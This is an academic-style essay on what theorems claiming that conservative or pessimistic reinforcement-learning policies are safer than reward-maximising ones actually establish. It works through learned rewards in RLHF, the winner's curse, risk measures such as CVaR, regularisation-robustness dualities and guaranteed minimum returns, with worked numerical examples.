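# What theorems that conservative policies are safer than reward-maximising ones actually establish

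## Learned rewards, cautious policies and the claims made for them

In reinforcement learning, a system learns how to act by maximising a numerical score called the reward. For many tasks nobody can specify the reward directly, so developers estimate it from data, usually people's judgements about which of two results is better, and train the system to maximise the estimate. Some of the highest estimates are too high, so a system that pursues them can score well on the estimate but badly by the standard people had in mind.

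One response is a conservative policy, which penalises options whose reward is uncertain or stays close to behaviour people already trust. Researchers have proved many theorems that conservative policies are safer than policies that simply maximise estimated reward, but "safer" means very different things in these theorems. Some of the claims are true by definition, while others guarantee a specific level of performance under conditions that a developer may be unable to check.

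### From human comparisons to a policy

Much of the recent work concerns language models, which developers tune by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the preference data it uses with a user's question about the president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the user preferred that answer. The question is the prompt, each answer is a response, and a language model is a policy, which is a rule $\pi$ that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

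The true reward, $r^*$, is the unknown function that scores each response as the people concerned would want it scored. The return of a policy is its average true reward,

$$J^*(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r^*(x,y)\,],$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the mix $\rho$ that users send and $y$ is the policy's response. (In tasks with many steps the return adds up the rewards along the way.)

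Comparisons give indirect evidence about $r^*$. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response $y$ to $y'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d = r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')$. Raters split evenly between two equally good responses, and a gap of 1 gives the better response 73% of the votes. Developers fit the learned reward $\hat r$ by looking for the function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula depends only on differences in reward, so comparisons cannot determine the zero of the scale, and a claim such as "this response is worth at least 0.55" has meaning only once the zero is set by convention.

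The plug-in maximiser, also called the greedy or vanilla policy, is the policy with the highest average learned reward. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. That penalty depends on how far the probabilities have moved, not on how precisely the data determine the rewards of the responses. For this reason *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes ordinary RLHF as treating the learned reward as if it were perfect. In its example, two responses have almost equal estimated rewards, and a plug-in maximiser chooses the one with the slightly higher estimate even though that estimate is far more uncertain.

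The uncertainty can be large. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for a single factual answer about who created Superman varied widely. Such disagreement is one way to estimate a learned reward's margin of error. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for doing this, expresses the result as an interval, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated uncertainty. All the reward functions that fit inside the intervals form a confidence set, the rewards that the developer treats as possible given the data. The set is valid if it contains $r^*$, but this is not guaranteed, since ten models trained on the same data can share the same mistake.

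### Three policies and one unknown number

Suppose a developer must choose among three policies. Policy A, the baseline, is the model now in use, and B and C are new. The developer has estimated each policy's return on a fixed scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Estimated return | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A (baseline) | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| B | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| C | 0.70 ± 0.30 | 0.40 to 1.00 |

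C has the highest estimated value, so it is the plug-in maximiser. Pessimism means maximising a lower confidence limit or, more generally, the worst-case value over the confidence set. This rule gives B, whose lower limit is 0.55, compared with 0.48 for A and 0.40 for C.

The choice depends on how cautious the rule is. If the developer subtracts $k$ times the margin from each estimate, the rule chooses C for $k$ below 0.4, B for $k$ from 0.4 to about 3.3, and the baseline for larger $k$. The rules used for language models can also be made more or less cautious. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compares three: averaging the scores of several reward models, taking the lowest score, and taking the average minus a multiple of the variance. It derives all three from one formula at different strengths of pessimism, and adds that the result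 is only as informative as the uncertainty estimate it uses.

Whether B or C is the better choice depends on C's true return, which nobody knows. Regret is the true return of the best policy, or of some named comparison policy, minus the true return of the chosen one. Suppose B's true return is 0.60. If C's is 0.90, the pessimistic developer has a regret of 0.30. If C's is 0.45, the maximising developer has a regret of 0.15 and has replaced the model in service with a worse one.

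C's margin is wide because the data contain few responses like C's. In other words, the data have poor coverage of C, where coverage means how well the data sample the actions and situations that a given policy would produce. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) measures coverage by the average, over the policy's own responses, of the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy that supplied the data. High values mean poor coverage. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, the ratio is 100. Theorems differ in how much coverage they need. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) ranks the usual assumptions from strongest to weakest. The strongest is uniform coverage, where the data include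 every action in every situation that some policy could reach. The weakest is single-policy coverage, where the data need only include what one optimal policy would do.

### The winner's curse

C has the highest of the three estimates, and that alone is a reason to suspect that its estimate is too high. Suppose every estimate is unbiased, so that its error would average zero over repeated rounds of data collection. Let $I$ be whichever option comes out on top in a given round. The top estimate is never smaller than the estimate for the truly best option, and the truly best option is never worth less than $I$, so

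$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r_I] \;\ge\; \max_i r^*_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[r^*_I].$$

On average, the winning option's estimated value is at least as high as its true value, and it is higher whenever noise can change which option wins. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name in decision analysis and proposed a Bayesian correction. The older name, the winner's curse, comes from auctions and tenders, where the contractor with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

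In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate then overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average. The overstatement shrinks as the options' true values move apart. In their corrected figures (Smith and Winkler, 2007), it is 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by one standard error and 0.07 when they differ by three. The overstatement grows with the number of options, and among equally good options with independent normal errors it averages about 1.03 standard errors for four and 1.77 for sixteen.

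The noisiest options account for most of the overstatement. If B and C are equally good, and the margins in the table are 95% intervals with normal errors, each has the higher estimate half the time. B's estimate is too high by about 0.003 on average when B comes out ahead, and C's is too high by about 0.12 when C does.

In that example, though, choosing C loses no true value. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, makes the general point that the curse lies in the inflated estimate, and the decision may still be a good one. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate two biases that are easy to confuse. The winner's estimate can exceed the true value of the best option, and it can exceed the winner's own true value. Subtracting the first gap from the second gives the expected regret, $\max_i r^*_i - \mathbb{E}[r^*_I]$. A proof that the maximiser's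 score is inflated therefore does not establish that a cautious rule would have chosen better.

Experiments with language models support both parts of this. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that scored better on a small test. When the test had 16 items, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 fresh items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Yet the stricter acceptance rules they tried, such as confirming each winner on a second set of items, did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. The loops involved no learned reward, but Hu and Tang consider the exploitation of reward models in RLHF the corresponding phenomenon.

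Estimated gains can also be false for reasons other than random noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates refugee placement in a setting where no assignment of people to cities could beat a random one. The standard method, which estimates outcomes with a model and then uses model estimates to judge the chosen assignment, still reported employment gains of around 60%. The paper also constructs cases where the false gain is arbitrarily large, even though the model is accurate on held-out data and a second model, trained on separate data, judges the decisions. Both models err in the same direction in regions with little data, and the optimiser moves the decisions into those regions.

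RLHF has the same structure. Liu and colleagues explain that the learned reward must be reliable not only on held-out comparisons but also on the responses that optimisation selects, which may be rare or absent in the data. In the extreme case, called over-optimisation, further increases in learned reward reduce the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell.

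### Uncertain rewards and random outcomes

The margin on C represents epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about which reward function is right, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in outcomes. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) explains the difference with a coin of unknown bias. Flipping the coin many times reveals its bias but doesn't make the next flip any less random.

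The two have different consequences for a deployed model. Suppose the developer knows that a fourth policy, D, has a return of exactly 0.60, though any single response scores either 0 or 1. Over a million conversations, D's average score should be close to 0.60. If C's true return is 0.45, its expected score stays at 0.45 however many conversations there are, because the same error in the learned reward affects all of them.

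A developer can make a policy cautious about chance outcomes or about uncertainty in the model. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that the two differ mathematically only in where a risk-averse utility function is applied. Applying it to the actual return makes the policy avoid unlucky outcomes, while applying it to the expected return under each possible model makes the policy avoid depending on a doubtful model. The two are also easy to confuse in practice. Banerjee and colleagues use a variance from either of two sources. One is disagreement among ten reward models, which is epistemic. For the other, they ask a language model to stand in for a diverse population and give a range of scores for a text, wider where people would disagree, and they define the true reward as the midpoint. That range measures differences in taste, which more data would not reduce.

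Aversion to gambling with resources is a third kind of caution. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to prefer a sure 40 dollars to an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. This kind of caution concerns what an AI wants rather than what its developers know about the reward.

### What "safer" can mean

A proof that choosing B is safer than choosing C may establish only that B does better on the conservative rule's own risk measure. A risk measure is any rule that turns a distribution of returns into one number, such as the average of the worst 5% of returns. Pessimism means choosing the option with the highest lower limit, which is B, so B does better by construction.

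It could establish a minimum true return, here that B's is at least 0.55. Or it could establish safe policy improvement, meaning that, with a stated probability, B's true return is at most a stated margin below A's. Here the intervals for A and B do not overlap, so if both are valid, B's true return is at least 0.03 higher than A's.

For a variance-aware version of RLHF, Banerjee and colleagues prove that the cautious policy is less likely than the reward-maximising one to perform worse than the reference policy. This comparative result doesn't put an upper bound on either probability, so both could be high.

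Regret bounds limit how far the chosen policy falls short of a better one. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares the bounds for a greedy and a pessimistic policy. The greedy bound requires good coverage of every policy that some candidate reward would favour, and the pessimistic bound replaces this requirement with a smaller coverage term.

A theorem may also limit harm relative to a trusted policy. In *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the new policy can give each action at most a fixed multiple of the probability that a safe policy gives it. The developer sets this multiple to keep estimated risk below a chosen level.

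Four questions tell these claims apart.

| Claim | Under which reward? | Compared with what? | Probability over what? | On which premise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better on its own risk measure | The rewards the developer has assumed | Every other available policy | The developer's assumed distribution, or none for a worst case | The policy maximises that measure |
| A minimum true return | The true reward | A fixed number | The data behind the intervals | The confidence set is valid |
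| No worse than the baseline | The true reward | The baseline, less a margin | The data | A valid bound on the difference between the two |
| Less likely to fall below the baseline | The true reward | The maximiser's chance of doing so | Errors in the learned reward | The assumed error model is right, and both policies have comparable freedom to move |
| Small regret | The true reward | The best policy, or a named one | The data | Valid error bounds, and coverage of the relevant policies |
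| Limited harm | A separate measure of harm, or the true reward | A trusted policy or a set level of risk | The data and the policy's own random choices | The trusted policy is safe enough |

Even when a theorem refers to true reward, whether a method is optimal can depend on how performance is measured. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) study a simple maximising method in which the model drafts N responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Earlier analyses measured expected true reward and found the method suboptimal. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often its response would win a comparison, and find that a properly tuned version is optimal on that measure while the earlier alternatives are not.

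The choice of comparison matters just as much. A proof that B beats C does not help a developer who could have kept A. A policy with small regret can also be worse than A. For example, if the best policy has a return of 0.60, a regret of 0.12 means a return of 0.48, which is below A's estimated 0.50.

"With 95% probability" has at least two meanings in these theorems. It can mean that, for a fixed true reward, the method would produce a correct interval in 95 of every 100 data sets. It can also mean that, given this data set and a prior belief, 95% of the posterior probability lies on rewards for which the claim holds. When a developer chooses among several policies, a guarantee about the chosen one generally requires all their intervals to be valid at once. If three intervals are each valid 95% of the time, all three are only guaranteed to be valid together at least 85% of the time.

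A theorem can be correct and the result still bad if the theorem's premise is false. If B's true return is 0.45, the pessimistic developer has replaced the baseline with a worse policy. This does not contradict the theorem, which guaranteed 0.55 only if the interval for B contained its true return.

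## Results that are true by definition

Some theorems about conservative policies cannot fail through a false premise about the true reward, because they make no claim about the true reward. Let $\rho(\pi)$ be any number that measures the risk of a policy, with lower numbers better, and let $\pi_\rho$ be a policy that minimises it over a set of available policies $\Pi$. Then

$$\rho(\pi_\rho) \;\le\; \rho(\pi) \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi.$$

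A conservative policy that minimises a risk score over a class $\Pi$ has, by definition, a score no higher than that of any other policy in $\Pi$. If $\Pi$ includes the plug-in maximiser, the conservative policy is therefore no riskier than it by that score. Where higher scores are better, as with a lower confidence limit, the conservative policy maximises the score and the inequality reverses.

The argument works for any $\rho$, even one unrelated to safety. For example, let $\rho(\pi)$ be the average number of times the letter "e" appears in a language model's responses. The same proof shows that the policy that minimises $\rho$ uses the letter no more often than the plug-in maximiser does. If the count were called "risk", this result would become a theorem that the policy is safer.

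The same reasoning also favours the maximiser. No policy has a higher average learned reward than the plug-in maximiser, so anyone who measures performance by average learned reward can prove that maximising does at least as well as every conservative rule.

### The usual risk measures

Real theorems use more sensible measures than counting letters. Suppose a developer has a probability distribution over reward functions, and let $X$ be a policy's expected return under a reward function drawn from that distribution. Let $\alpha$ be a small share, such as 10%.

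- The worst case is the lowest value of $X$ over all the reward functions the developer considers possible.
- Value at risk (VaR) is the cut-off for the worst $\alpha$ of cases, $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \min\{z : P(X \le z) \ge \alpha\}$.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst $\alpha$ of cases. A formula that also works when $X$ takes only a few values is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_\sigma \{\sigma - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[\max(\sigma - X, 0)]\}$.
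- Mean minus variance is $\mathbb{E}[X] - k\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$, where the developer chooses $k$.

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, simulate a robot that can reach its goal by crossing a patch of grey ground or by going round it. The patch may be harmless grass or grass that hides mud and holes. They give crossing five possible values: −500 and −40 with probability 5% each, 0 with probability 20%, 40 with probability 30% and 50 with probability 40%. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that going round is worth 0.

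| Measure | Cross | Go round |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 0 |
| Worst case | −500 | 0 |
| VaR, worst 10% | −40 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −270 | 0 |
| Mean minus 0.001 × variance | −9 | 0 |

The CVaR of crossing is the average of −500 and −40, which are equally likely and together make up the worst 10% of outcomes. For the last row, the mean of the squared values is 14,060, so the variance is 14,060 − 25 = 14,035, and 5 − 14.035 is about −9. Crossing ranks higher by the mean, but going round ranks higher by the other four measures, including CVaR for every share below 90%.

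None of these numbers depends on what the ground is really like. The cautious robot's CVaR is 270 higher than the other robot's whether crossing is actually worth 50 or −500. In the first case the cautious robot has given up 50, and in the second it has avoided a loss of 500.

The choice of measure matters a good deal. VaR depends only on where the cut-off falls, so it would still be −40 if the worst value were −5 million. The result can also change with the exact definition of VaR. The definition above comes from *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025). Javed and colleagues use one that differs only when the cut-off falls exactly on a jump in the distribution, as it does here. By their definition, the VaR of crossing is 0, the same as for going round.

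Mean minus variance has a worse defect, because it can select a policy that is worse than an alternative under every reward function the developer considers possible. Suppose one policy is worth 0 under every possible reward function, and another is worth 1 under half of them and 11 under the rest. The second has a mean of 6 and a variance of 25, so with $k = 1$ it scores −19. The rule selects the first, which scores 0 and counts as less risky because its variance is zero. Mead and colleagues note that neither VaR nor mean–variance measures are coherent, meaning that each breaks at least one of a standard list of consistency conditions. CVaR satisfies all of these conditions.

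The basic inequality can be a useful step in a longer proof. Mead and colleagues train policies for CVaR over random outcomes, with a known reward. Their method truncates every return above a cap. The cap must not be set below a safe minimum, and that minimum must not exceed the best policy's VaR, which nobody knows in advance. But no policy has a higher CVaR than the best one, and a policy's CVaR never exceeds its VaR. The CVaR of any policy, such as one that never bets in a betting game, is therefore a valid minimum.

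### Better under the same posterior

In published comparisons the inequality is harder to spot. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, consider a grid of white and red cells and a single demonstration, which leaves the cost of the red cells unclear. They draw 2,000 reward functions from the posterior, the distribution that results from updating a prior belief on the demonstration, and compute the policy that maximises

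$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X),$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 (only the tail matters) to 1 (only the mean matters). To compare it with two older methods without committing to one true reward, they evaluate every policy across the same posterior. Their method does better than both on mean and CVaR together.

This result was to be expected, because for $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, no policy can beat an exact maximiser of this sum on both quantities, whatever the true penalty for the red cells. The size of the gap does show how poorly the older methods suit this objective. Brown and colleagues caution that their method does not guarantee safety.

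The inequality is guaranteed only when the optimisation is exact, so measuring CVaR in harder problems tests how well the optimiser works. Javed and colleagues use gradient steps to maximise the same sum in tasks too large for exact methods. In the navigation task, training for CVaR alone was unstable and produced a policy with a worse mean and a worse CVaR than one trained with $\lambda = 0.2$.

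They also report a comparison that their policy could have lost. A simulated robot learned from three pairs of ranked demonstrations to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. Their policy collected 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 3.4 for the best of five other methods, and spent 0.1 steps in the border, compared with 1.2 or more for the other methods. These counts do not depend on the posterior, so they are evidence about the task, but they are experimental results that no theorem predicted. They are also for the best value of $\lambda$, so the winner's curse may explain a little of the gap.

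The same question applies to *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), which trains a policy to optimise CVaR under a reward distribution learned from human preferences. The paper reports that this policy outperforms other methods, especially in the worst case. That result is informative to the extent that the scores come from the task's own reward, because scores from the learned distribution would favour the CVaR policy anyway.

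Pessimistic values can mislead in the same way. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot-machine arms. All the data come from the first arm, which pays out half the time. An ensemble of reward models is about ten times as uncertain about the second arm as about the first. With a large enough penalty on this uncertainty, the algorithm always selects the first arm, even if the second pays out every time. A developer could still truthfully report that this choice has the higher pessimistic value.

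### When a penalty equals a worst case

The most sophisticated version of the inequality concerns regularisation, subtracting a penalty from the objective. Several papers prove that a regularised objective equals a worst case over a set of reward functions, and conclude that regularised policies are robust to errors in the reward. The equality is correct, but in many of these results the regulariser determines the set, and nothing connects the set to the true reward.

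The RLHF penalty for moving away from the reference policy is usually a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$. The derivation for a single prompt is short. Imagine an opponent who changes the learned reward of each response from $\hat r(y)$ to $\hat r(y) - \Delta(y)$, lowering it where $\Delta$ is positive and raising it where $\Delta$ is negative. The opponent has a limited budget:

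$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\beta \Delta(y)} \;\le\; 1.$$

The claim is that, for every policy $\pi$, the worst the opponent can do is

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r - \Delta] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

To prove it, assume that both policies give every response some probability. Because the logarithm is concave, any $\Delta$ within the budget satisfies

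$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta\Delta(y)}}{\pi(y)}\right] \le \log \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta\Delta(y)} \le 0.$$

The opponent therefore cannot lower the average reward by more than $\mathrm{KL}/\beta$. The choice $\Delta(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ achieves exactly that reduction and uses the whole budget, since it turns the sum into $\sum_y \pi(y) = 1$. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) proves this result for a wider family of penalties and for tasks with many steps.

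So the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward also has the best worst case over this set of rewards. The set depends only on $\hat r$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\beta$, so, like the penalty itself, it takes no account of how precisely the data determine the rewards. No response in it can have its reward lowered by more than $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$. The true reward belongs to the set only if

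$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\beta(\hat r - r^*)}\right] \le 1,$$

which requires, among other things, that the learned reward does not overestimate the reference policy's responses on average. Nothing in the derivation makes this condition true.

Such sets are only loosely connected to the errors that matter. For example, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) studies a method that adds a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's choices. In the paper's illustration, two arms have rewards of 2 and 1. With a weight of 1 on entropy, the best policy selects the first arm 73% of the time. The worst-case reward in the analysis is $r - \log\pi$, which is 2.31 for each arm and therefore higher than either arm's original reward.

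Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards a 50–50 reference policy lowers the objective by a constant, $\log 2$, so the best policy is the same. But the worst-case reward becomes 1.62 for each arm, a reduction for the first and an increase for the second. Brekelmans and colleagues point out this difference and recommend the KL form for analysis, because an entropy bonus on its own gives robustness only to increases in reward. The policy and its true return are the same under both forms, so the choice of a constant determines which errors the policy is "robust" to. If the true rewards are 0 for the first arm and 1 for the second, the policy earns 0.27. This doesn't contradict either theorem, because these rewards lie outside both sets.

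In Eysenbach and Levine's theorem the set of rewards also changes with the policy, so the theorem may compare two policies against different sets of rewards. They test it on four simulated control tasks by scoring policies on $r - \log\pi$, and find that the entropy method does well and standard reinforcement learning does not. But the average of $r - \log\pi$ over a policy's own actions is its expected reward plus its entropy, which is what the entropy method maximises in training. Another of their experiments is more informative because the entropy method could have done worse, although it concerns changes in the environment rather than errors in the reward. They trained a robot arm to insert a peg and then searched for the worst position of the hole. When the hole could move by 1.5 or 2 cm, only the entropy-trained policy still succeeded.

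*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extends the duality to any concave objective over the situations a policy visits and the actions it takes. The policy that maximises the objective is always optimal for some worst-case reward, and the objective determines the opponent's penalty for changing the reward. The result covers imitating an expert and exploring as widely as possible, neither of which needs a reward function. If a policy trained without any reward counts as reward-robust, a developer cannot learn much from the label about errors in a learned reward.

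*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that entropy-regularised learning can solve every reward-robust problem if it is given a suitable reward. For any set of rewards, the proof takes the policy $\pi^\dagger$ with the best worst case over that set and defines a new reward $r = \log \pi^\dagger$. Expected reward plus entropy is then $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^\dagger)$, which is highest when $\pi = \pi^\dagger$. Writing down $r$ therefore requires having already solved the robust problem. The same construction would work equally well with a harmful policy in place of $\pi^\dagger$.

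A developer can also start from the set and derive the penalty. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, show that if the rewards in a given situation may differ from the estimates by any vector of length at most $c$, the worst case is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - c\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_y \pi(y)^2}.$$

Here $c$ can be the margin of error on the rewards, measured from the data, which ties the penalty to what the developer knows. For the entropy and KL penalties, Derman and colleagues have to use sets that depend on the policy. Their set for the KL penalty is smaller than the one Brekelmans and colleagues use for the same penalty, and has a different shape, so the penalty alone does not determine which errors it is supposed to cover.

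### The replacement test

The test for all these results is to replace $r^*$ in the conclusion with an arbitrary function $g$, such as one that scores every response as zero, while keeping the data, the learned reward and the theorem's premises unchanged. If the conclusion is still true for every $g$, the theorem contains no information about the true reward.

In the earlier example with policies A, B and C, the claim that B has a higher lower limit than C stays true whatever replaces $r^*$, because $r^*$ does not appear in it. The claim that B's true return is at least 0.55 if its interval is valid can become false. Replacing $r^*$ with $g = 0$ changes the conclusion to $0 \ge 0.55$, which is false, so the original claim depends on $r^*$.

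The substitution of $g$ for $r^*$ should leave the premises unchanged. Replacing $r^*$ throughout would make a real guarantee look empty, because "If $g$ lies in the confidence set, then $g$ gives B at least 0.55" is true for every $g$.

The test is most useful when a theorem refers to the true reward. Brown and colleagues, for instance, write $R$ for the random variable that represents the true reward, but $R$ is a draw from the posterior, which does not depend on $r^*$ once the data are fixed. A statement about the CVaR of a policy's return under $R$ can therefore sound like a statement about $r^*$, but it remains true whatever reward replaces $r^*$. The KL duality also holds for any $r^*$, but concluding that the policy's true return is at least its penalised value requires the further premise that $r^*$ belongs to the opponent's set.

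### What the results are good for

A result that establishes nothing about the true reward can still help a developer who trusts the distribution over rewards. The policies that maximise $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)$ for different values of $\lambda$ show how much mean return the developer must give up for each improvement in CVaR. If the robot crosses the grey ground with probability $p$, its mean return is $5p$ and its 10% CVaR is $-270p$, so each point of mean return gained lowers the CVaR by 54 points. People can reasonably disagree about whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

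Brown and colleagues compute such trade-offs by linear programming, a standard method that finds exact solutions, and solve problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. In one example, a factory must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Leaving a machine alone usually costs little but occasionally costs a great deal. The policy that maximises the mean never replaces anything. The policy that maximises CVaR over the worst 1% always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes does so earlier. Policies in between greatly improve the worst outcomes while lowering the mean only slightly.

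Duality also saves computation. Finding the worst case directly means solving a minimisation problem at every step, whereas the penalty is a single formula. On a five-by-five grid with uncertain rewards and movements, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalty and in 54.8 seconds by direct minimisation, and got the same value both ways.

The inequality is one of two steps in proving a guarantee about true return. If a confidence set contains $r^*$, every policy's true return is at least its worst-case value over the set, and by the inequality no available policy has a higher worst-case value than the pessimistic one. The other step, showing that the set contains $r^*$, depends on the data and on assumptions about how people produced them.

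## Guaranteed minimum return under the true reward

Some theorems put a floor under a policy's true return. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that a method chooses from the data, and let $L$ be a number that it computes from the same data. The guarantee is

$$P\big(J^*(\hat\pi) \ge L\big) \;\ge\; 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is an accepted chance of error, such as 5%. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, call such an $L$ a safe return estimate. On a scale from 0 to 1, $L = 0$ qualifies for every policy, so a guarantee is only as useful as its $L$ is high.

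### The proof and its premise

Let $\mathcal{R}$ be a confidence set computed from the data, and let $J_r(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$. The pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst case, so set

$$L = \max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J_r(\pi) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J_r(\hat\pi).$$

The proof has two steps. First, if $r^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{R}$, then $\hat\pi$ earns at least $L$ under $r^*$, because it earns at least $L$ under every function in the set. Second, the set contains $r^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Together,

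$$P\big(J^*(\hat\pi) \ge L\big) \;\ge\; P(r^* \in \mathcal{R}) \;\ge\; 1-\delta.$$

*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) gives essentially this proof in four lines for a related problem, where the reward is known but the transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one situation to another) are uncertain.

The first step follows from logic alone and holds for any set. The second step connects the result to the true reward by assuming, without proof, that the confidence set is valid.

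In the running example, the floor for policy B is 0.55. If the developer had chosen B before collecting any data, this floor would hold with at least 95% probability. But the developer chose B after looking at three intervals, and the simplest way to account for that is to require all three to be valid. That lowers the guarantee to 85%, because the three 5% chances of error can add up to 15%.

A floor depends only on the lower limits. If each interval misses equally often on either side, each lower limit fails 2.5% of the time, and all three hold together at least 92.5% of the time. With normal errors, the developer can raise this guarantee to 95% by subtracting 2.13 standard errors from each estimate instead of 1.96. B's floor then drops only slightly, from 0.55 to about 0.546, because there are only three policies.

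From the data alone, no method can guarantee more than the lowest possible reward for a response that the data never include. The data would look exactly the same if that response had the lowest possible reward, so any higher guarantee would be wrong in that case. *StepCOPS* (2026), which certifies language-model policies from logged data, proves a result of this kind for actions that never appear in the log. If rewards have no known minimum, no finite guarantee is valid for such actions. A developer can do better only by assuming that the missing response resembles responses in the data, which is the assumption behind using a reward model to generalise.

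### Why selection breaks a valid bound

*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to compute a lower bound on a new policy's return from runs of other policies. Each recorded return is weighted by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take the recorded actions than the policy that produced them. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return, and standard statistical methods then give a lower bound.

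A limit of this kind is valid for a policy chosen in advance. Suppose instead that a developer computes a 95% lower limit for each of $k$ policies and deploys the one with the highest limit. Suppose also that every policy has a true return of 0.50 and that the estimates have independent normal errors of equal size. The deployed policy's limit is above its true return if any of the $k$ limits is above 0.50, which happens with probability $1 - 0.95^k$. That is about 10% for two policies, 40% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

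A rule that picks the policy with the highest lower limit on return tends to pick one whose limit is too high. This is the winner's curse applied to lower limits, and pessimism doesn't prevent it. To address it, the developer can widen the limits until they hold for all policies simultaneously, test the chosen policy on data not used to choose it, or adopt a Bayesian reading in which the data are fixed and the reward is uncertain.

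### Covering every policy at once

If the confidence set is valid, the floors of all policies hold simultaneously, so the chosen policy's floor holds however the developer chose it. At 95% confidence, at least 95% of data sets would produce floors that are all correct.

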